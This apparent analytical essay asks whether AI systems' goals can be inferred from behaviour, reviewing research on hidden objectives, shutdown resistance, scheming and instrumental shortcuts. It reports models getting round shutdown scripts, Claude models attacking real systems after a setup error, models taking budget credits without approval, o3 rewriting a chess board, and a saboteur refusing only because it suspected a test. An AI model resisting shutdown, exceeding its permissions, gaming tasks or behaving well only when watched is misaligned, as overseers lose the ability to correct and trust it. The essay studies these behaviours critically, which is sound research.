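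Suppressing a pattern tests the researchers' reading of it, because removing a pattern that merely accompanied the behaviour would not change the behaviour. However, the method relies on comparison with reference models that the researchers knew did not have the planted objectives. If a whole generation of models acquired the same goal from similar training, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. This is a realistic worry, since Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew more capable.

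Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict a model's utility for an outcome from its internal activations. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. But they trained it on the model's answers, so it can capture only the preferences those answers express. If a model consistently concealed a preference, the formula would learn to predict the utilities implied by its misleading answers.

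Reading activations has been less useful when investigators don't know what they are looking for. In the AuditBench tests, tools of this kind raised the investigating agent's success from about 40 to 47 per cent on models that were trained on documents and trained less strongly against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. One tool, which pushed a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced overall success to 22 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence from its tools but couldn't tell it from noise or turn it into a correct guess.

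### Working back from behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning, an approach associated with a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, starts from a system's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Behaviour alone can't identify a single reward, because indifference between all outcomes would fit any action, just as it would fit any purchase. The researcher must also assume something about how well the system pursues its rewards. A system that reports a password might be taking the best action under a reward for reporting it, or the worst action under a reward for using it. Nobody would take the second explanation seriously for a capable system, but only because they already believe the system is competent, and that belief doesn't come from seeing it report the password.

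More plausible explanations can be just as hard to separate. Suppose two systems play a game in which each may put tokens into a shared pot. Every token in the pot grows to 1.5 tokens and the players split the total evenly, so a player who puts in one token gets 0.75 back and gives 0.75 to the other. A system that cares about its partner will contribute if it values the partner's tokens at more than a third of its own. A system that cares only about itself will also contribute if it expects each token it puts in to raise its partner's contribution in the next round by more than a third of a token. The two behave alike until the last round, when the selfish system has nothing more to gain by contributing and should stop.

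Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate language models' preferences together with how they make decisions. Their formula allows for a model that discounts the future, looks only one step ahead, repeats its last move or sometimes chooses at random. They fitted it to language models playing three games about shared resources. They also gave the models fifteen standard tests of preferences, some based on giving decisions like those Andreoni and Miller used.

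The students' gifts had helped predict cooperation elsewhere, but the language models' answers to the standard tests did not consistently predict how they played the games. Formulas fitted to one game did help predict play in the others, which is evidence of something stable. But all three games involved the same few concerns: the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The formulas' success in these games gives little reason to expect them to predict well what a system will do when it finds a password.

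The goals inferred from a model's choices also depend on its beliefs. If a model diagnoses an illness in a patient it gives a 20 per cent chance of being ill, the diagnosis implies that it regards missing an illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, the diagnosis implies only that it regards a missed illness as at least as bad as a false alarm. In their medical tests, Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for its probability separately and then worked out the costs. Random errors in the probabilities hardly changed the results. That finding does not cover deliberate misreporting, and a system that was hiding its aims would have a reason to misreport its beliefs.

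The costs that the researchers estimated matched between 61 and 82 per cent of the models' decisions. The costs that the models claimed to use, when asked about the task in general, matched between 24 and 58 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' estimates, because they fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, one model's description of its own priorities predicted its decisions less often than a random choice among the three possible actions would have.

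They also put these estimates to a harder test. If a model has lasting priorities, telling it the true probability that a patient is ill should change its beliefs but not its priorities. The researchers used the estimated costs to predict how much each model's decisions would improve, but the predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they estimated the costs again from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, because the models now acted as if deferring a decision had a higher cost than before.

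Estimating the costs again is like supposing that the shopper's tastes changed between Monday and Friday. The new explanation may well be true, and it identifies a surprising effect of giving a model a number. But it came after the decisions, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them. The researchers' predictions were better when they told the models which costs to use. The improvements they predicted from the earlier estimates then had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements.

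It also helps to measure how well any goal describes a system before asking which goal it has. Mazeika and colleagues did this for instrumental goals by inventing twenty situations, each with two starting points that could lead to either of two endings. If the good ending counts as 1 and the bad one as 0, an agent that values the starting points only as means should assign 0.7 to one with a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and 0.2 to one with a 20 per cent chance. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and the pattern vanished when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. Instrumental convergence requires something like this pattern, but models with harmless ends would pass the test as easily as models with dangerous ones.

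### Copies, tests and successors

Some of this research would be impossible with people. Khan and colleagues could ask GPT-4o a question in two formats without it remembering its first answer, but a voter who tells an interviewer in January that voting is a duty may repeat it in October to seem consistent. Researchers can also train two copies of a model differently and attribute the difference in their behaviour to the training, whereas nobody can raise the same person twice, once with a sense of duty and once without. Outsiders often lack the access to do this, as Wang and colleagues did, but developers have it.

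However, AI systems can recognise tests, whereas voters rarely suspect that an election is an experiment. Treutlein and colleagues say their audit did not address this problem. While deciding whether to grant an improper request, one of their saboteurs wrote that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust to use later. It refused, and an auditor who had seen only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

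Wang and colleagues think it matters less for their results if a model recognizes that it is being tested, because the model had to do the work it chose and had no obvious right answer to give. This is reasonable for a choice between a task about temperatures and one about metaphors. But whether to use a stolen password has an obvious right answer, so a system could most easily fake its answers to the questions operators care about most.

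Repeated tests help if the system sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a system that wanted control would mistake one test in ten for a real opportunity and act on half of those, revealing its goal in one test out of twenty. A single good result would barely reduce an operator's 10 per cent suspicion, as with the password, but fifty independent good results should bring it below 1 per cent. But if all fifty tests share a flaw that the system has noticed, such as an oddly worded prompt, they provide little more evidence than one.

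Developers also replace their models much faster than voters change their minds. A survey of voters' sense of duty can stay informative for years, but a new model's preferences may differ from its predecessor's. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, more capable models were more averse to tedious work than weaker ones, and strong models' choices between professional tasks tended to resemble those of other strong models more than those of weak ones. A developer who has tested one model thoroughly can therefore at most project a trend onto its successor. She can check whether the trend is reliable by writing down what she expects the successor to prefer before she tests it.

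## Which other replies carry over to AI?

Rational choice theorists also made four defences of the theory that did not depend on measuring preferences. They said that it is a framework rather than a hypothesis, that critics should compare it with its rivals, that it predicts changes in behaviour better than it predicts levels, and that competition removes people and firms that fail to maximise. All four have counterparts in arguments about AI, and some work better there than they did in political science.

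### A framework for research

Johnson held that a failed model counted only against the goals, beliefs and rules that a theorist had added to the thin theory. Researchers can treat instrumental convergence the same way. They can use it to list behaviors to look for, such as resistance to shutdown. If an AI system shows none of them, they can conclude that its goals were not the kind that lead to those behaviors or that it had too little ability.

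Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) defend the theory along these lines in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of properties that could cause developers to lose control of an AI system, and rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it and would hold up in real use. No study did well on real use. They called the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning suggestive but seriously flawed. They say their review does not disconfirm the theoretical arguments, because the tests are flawed and the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems than those they covered, which date from mid-2025 or earlier.

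This is reasonable, since a flawed test of an older model can't refute a claim about a stronger one. But, as with Johnson's models, positive results can't support the theory unless negative ones would count against it. Uuk and colleagues also think researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties.

The framework is also little help to an operator deciding whether to give a particular system access to the company's servers. Bostrom's thesis is that survival helps with a wide range of goals taken one at a time. But as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a system may have many goals, and survival could help with one while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. To tell whether survival serves the whole set, the operator would have to know what the goals are and how much weight each one has.

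Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that also depends on what the system wants. Thornley considers an agent that can affect the chance that somebody presses its shutdown button. Given six assumptions, the agent will stop the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

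Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A system could similarly prefer to keep running and still stop on request. The comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because a dog that obeys the orders it hears might run out of earshot before the order comes. A system would also have to be averse to preventing the request, and Thornley's assumption rules out that aversion. Whether the assumption is true of a given model depends on how its developers trained it, so it can't be determined from the theorem or the wider framework.

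### Explanations of shutdown resistance

Shepsle and others complained that Green and Shapiro had not compared rational choice theory with a specific competing theory. Researchers can make such comparisons more easily with AI, because they can run the same model hundreds of times, changing only one instruction.

In 2025 Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. They may have done this to keep running. But they had also been told to finish the problems, which the shutdown would prevent, and nobody had told them whether finishing or allowing the shutdown mattered more.

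When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested the same two explanations on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a similar setting. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away, so trying to save its answers first counted as resisting. By this strict measure, the model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When they told it beforehand to accept a shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent, and when they added that this took priority over the maths, it complied every time.

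They then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, not just stopped. It still complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini with the same instructions. All three also complied without the clearer instructions when the shutdown order came after they had finished the maths.

A strong desire to survive should have shown up in at least some of these tests, so they are good evidence that the models didn't have one. A weaker desire is harder to rule out. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade saw more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. The two results are compatible if clear instructions outweigh a mild preference for survival, and the DeepMind researchers accept that such a preference may exist. They also found that in a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply without a warning, its reasoning included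 the thought that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

The reanalysis is less successful against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a model to value survival for its own sake. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a maths task is what the thesis describes. Another replied that this is narrow instrumental reasoning about one task, and that the experiment gives no reason to think models have a general tendency to preserve themselves. The first answered that the general tendency is the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

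The first commenter is right about what the thesis covers. But the experiment can't show whether Gemini was reasoning instrumentally or was confused, because giving shutdown priority over the maths, or having it come after the maths, removes both the confusion and the reason to resist. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to keep the instructions equally clear and change only whether resistance helps with the task.

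In September 2026, Anthropic had to choose between explanations of more serious behaviour. It was assessing four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In July, the company had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its main evidence was statements to that effect in the models' written reasoning.

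That explanation relied on a belief chosen to fit the behaviour, and Anthropic later tested it. Researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence. If one model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, clearer signs that the targets were real should have stopped it. They made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had realised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. That model attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it wasn't allowed to.

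Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness in pursuing its task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks. The company was judging its own models, though it has given the evaluation organisation METR access for an independent investigation. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the incidents support a modest version of instrumental convergence, since the models took access that nobody had given them because it helped with a task, but not the claim that they wanted the access for later.

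### Controls in research on scheming

The nearest counterpart to Green and Shapiro's book is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such stories without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

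Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but models that were simply following instructions would also have given wrong answers. Another study counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, although they could have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 did cheat, because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of its games.

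Researchers could test the shutdown results with a harmless story. They could instruct a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as models waver over shutdown, the frightening part of the shutdown result comes from the story. The dessert test provides a useful null hypothesis because it predicts how often models should resist shutdown if they are only wavering between conflicting instructions.

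Green and Shapiro objected to theorists who could explain any behaviour, whereas Summerfield and colleagues object to researchers who count too many kinds of behaviour as scheming. In both cases, the remedy is for researchers to specify in advance what would not count. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They praise some studies for good controls, including an Anthropic experiment that compared how models answered when they had and hadn't been led to expect retraining.

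One instance of blackmail is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model never blackmails anyone, but researchers need a control group to say how often models do something, or why. Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. They are right that the size of a danger doesn't make it more probable, but developers can reasonably take precautions against dangers they think improbable.

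### Predicting changes in behaviour

Some defenders of the voting equation claimed only that it predicts changes, such as lower turnout when voting becomes harder. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that a correct prediction of this kind may be weak evidence that people are rational. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) describes his model, in which shoppers choose at random from what they can afford.

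Suppose many such shoppers each have 10 to spend on apples and loaves, which cost 1 each. If every point on the budget line is equally likely, they buy 5 apples on average. When the price of apples rises to 2, nobody can afford more than 5, and the average falls to 2.5. Even if each shopper receives enough extra money to buy the old average basket, which now costs 15, the average falls to 3.75. Demand falls when the price rises, as it would if the shoppers were maximising utility, although none of them prefers any basket to another.

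Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not fully removed rationality, because his shoppers still take prices as given. The objection matters for a theory of how markets set prices, but not for calculating what a shopper buys at prices already set. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six demand experiments that used Becker's random shopper as the alternative to rational choice. Bronars's simulated shoppers served much the same purpose.

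In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested AI systems while changing one condition at a time. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model had to stop a cloud service from slowing down for lack of budget, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. The table shows how each change affected the rate.

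| Change | Effect on use of the shortcut (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rule against it vague | +4.8 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |
| Making success critical | 0.0 |
| Adding a threat to existence | −0.5 |

The largest effect is not the best evidence of instrumental reasoning, because a model that tried actions at random until it finished would also use the shortcut more often if nothing else worked. Becker's shoppers similarly buy fewer apples when they can afford fewer (the comparison is this report's inference). Making a permitted shortcut useless is a better test, because the model can still take the shortcut but no longer has a reason to. Use fell from 17 runs in 210 to 1, which random choice would not explain. But since the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, this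 shows that models notice what is useful, not that they will break rules to get it.

Raising the stakes had no effect, but this is weak evidence against the view that models weigh costs against benefits. The official procedure was open in those runs, and the models almost always finished the task when it was open. A maximiser that could succeed honestly would have no reason to cheat, however much success was worth. Raising the stakes with the procedure blocked would have been a better test, but the experiment did not include that combination.

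Even with the procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in only 37 of 210 runs. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was short of credits and left the work unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later. The two Gemini models had cheated in 13 of 18 blocked runs. In a small follow-up, reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. An operator can use this result without knowing whether the models have any lasting goal.

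In other experiments, researchers varied what they told the models to care about. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) found that risky choices became more common in every model tested when a prompt stressed the task, the model's own value or its long-term interests. In *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), an explicit long-term goal raised scheming far more than pressure did. But the goals were things like self-preservation, so the result can't show that models would adopt such goals as a means to something else. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make the related complaint that InstrumentalEval, a 2025 test of whether models pursue instrumental goals, is narrow.

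Some changes in behaviour have no sensible explanation in terms of goals. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) rescaled the payoffs in games without changing the consequences for anyone. A consistent maximiser should play the same way whether a prize is 3 points or 30, as long as every other payoff also grows tenfold. One model's cooperation shifted by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cooperation often moved in opposite directions across the five models. A theorist who saw one of these shifts before predicting it could easily have explained it as greed or caution. To claim that a model is responding to incentives, researchers need to predict the direction of a change in behaviour and check that irrelevant changes to the game do not have similar effects.

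### Whether training selects maximisers

Milton Friedman argued that economists' assumptions should be judged by the predictions they yield. On this as-if defence, it doesn't matter whether shoppers calculate, as long as they behave as if they did. Economists often add that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profit, so the survivors will look like maximisers whatever their managers were thinking.

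Becker's result weakens the first part of the defence. Shoppers who choose at random would also buy less of a good on average when its price rises, so evidence that people do this gives no reason to prefer the as-if maximiser. The argument about competition, by contrast, gives a reason to expect maximisers before anyone has observed their behaviour.

Yudkowsky's argument that optimisation will weed out agents vulnerable to sure losses, like the one on the round trip to San Francisco, is of this second kind. Tarsney is sceptical and refers readers to critical assessments by Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales. Thorstad also cites Bales's doubts about whether AI systems are well described as maximising goals.

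An agent can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility. Suppose a system can't rank a fast server against a large one, and adding a small fee to either wouldn't settle the matter. A trader could give the system a large server in exchange for its fast one, then reverse the swap for a fee, leaving the system with its original server but poorer. The system can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. It would still have no ranking of the two servers, which an expected utility maximiser must have, and training that penalised losses would not push it to form one.

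Training also penalises only the mistakes that come up during training. A firm that wastes money on every sale will soon fail, but one that would waste money only in a situation that never arises can survive indefinitely. The shifts in cooperation after rescaling suggest that trained models still have inconsistencies of this sort. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' stated preferences contained fewer cycles. The selection argument predicts this trend, and the opposite trend would have counted against it.

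What training selects for also matters. Firms in a competitive market survive by making a profit, whereas developers reward a model for many things, including following instructions and stopping when told to. Anthropic looked for signs that its training had encouraged the biased reasoning behind the 2026 incidents. It found examples in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour made such reasoning rarer on a separate test. Developers can therefore measure whether training encourages or discourages a behaviour instead of inferring it from a general argument about competition. However, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, so its evidence doesn't show that training is harmless.

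Even if training produced perfect maximisers, they would be rational only in the thin sense and could still prefer reporting a password to using it.
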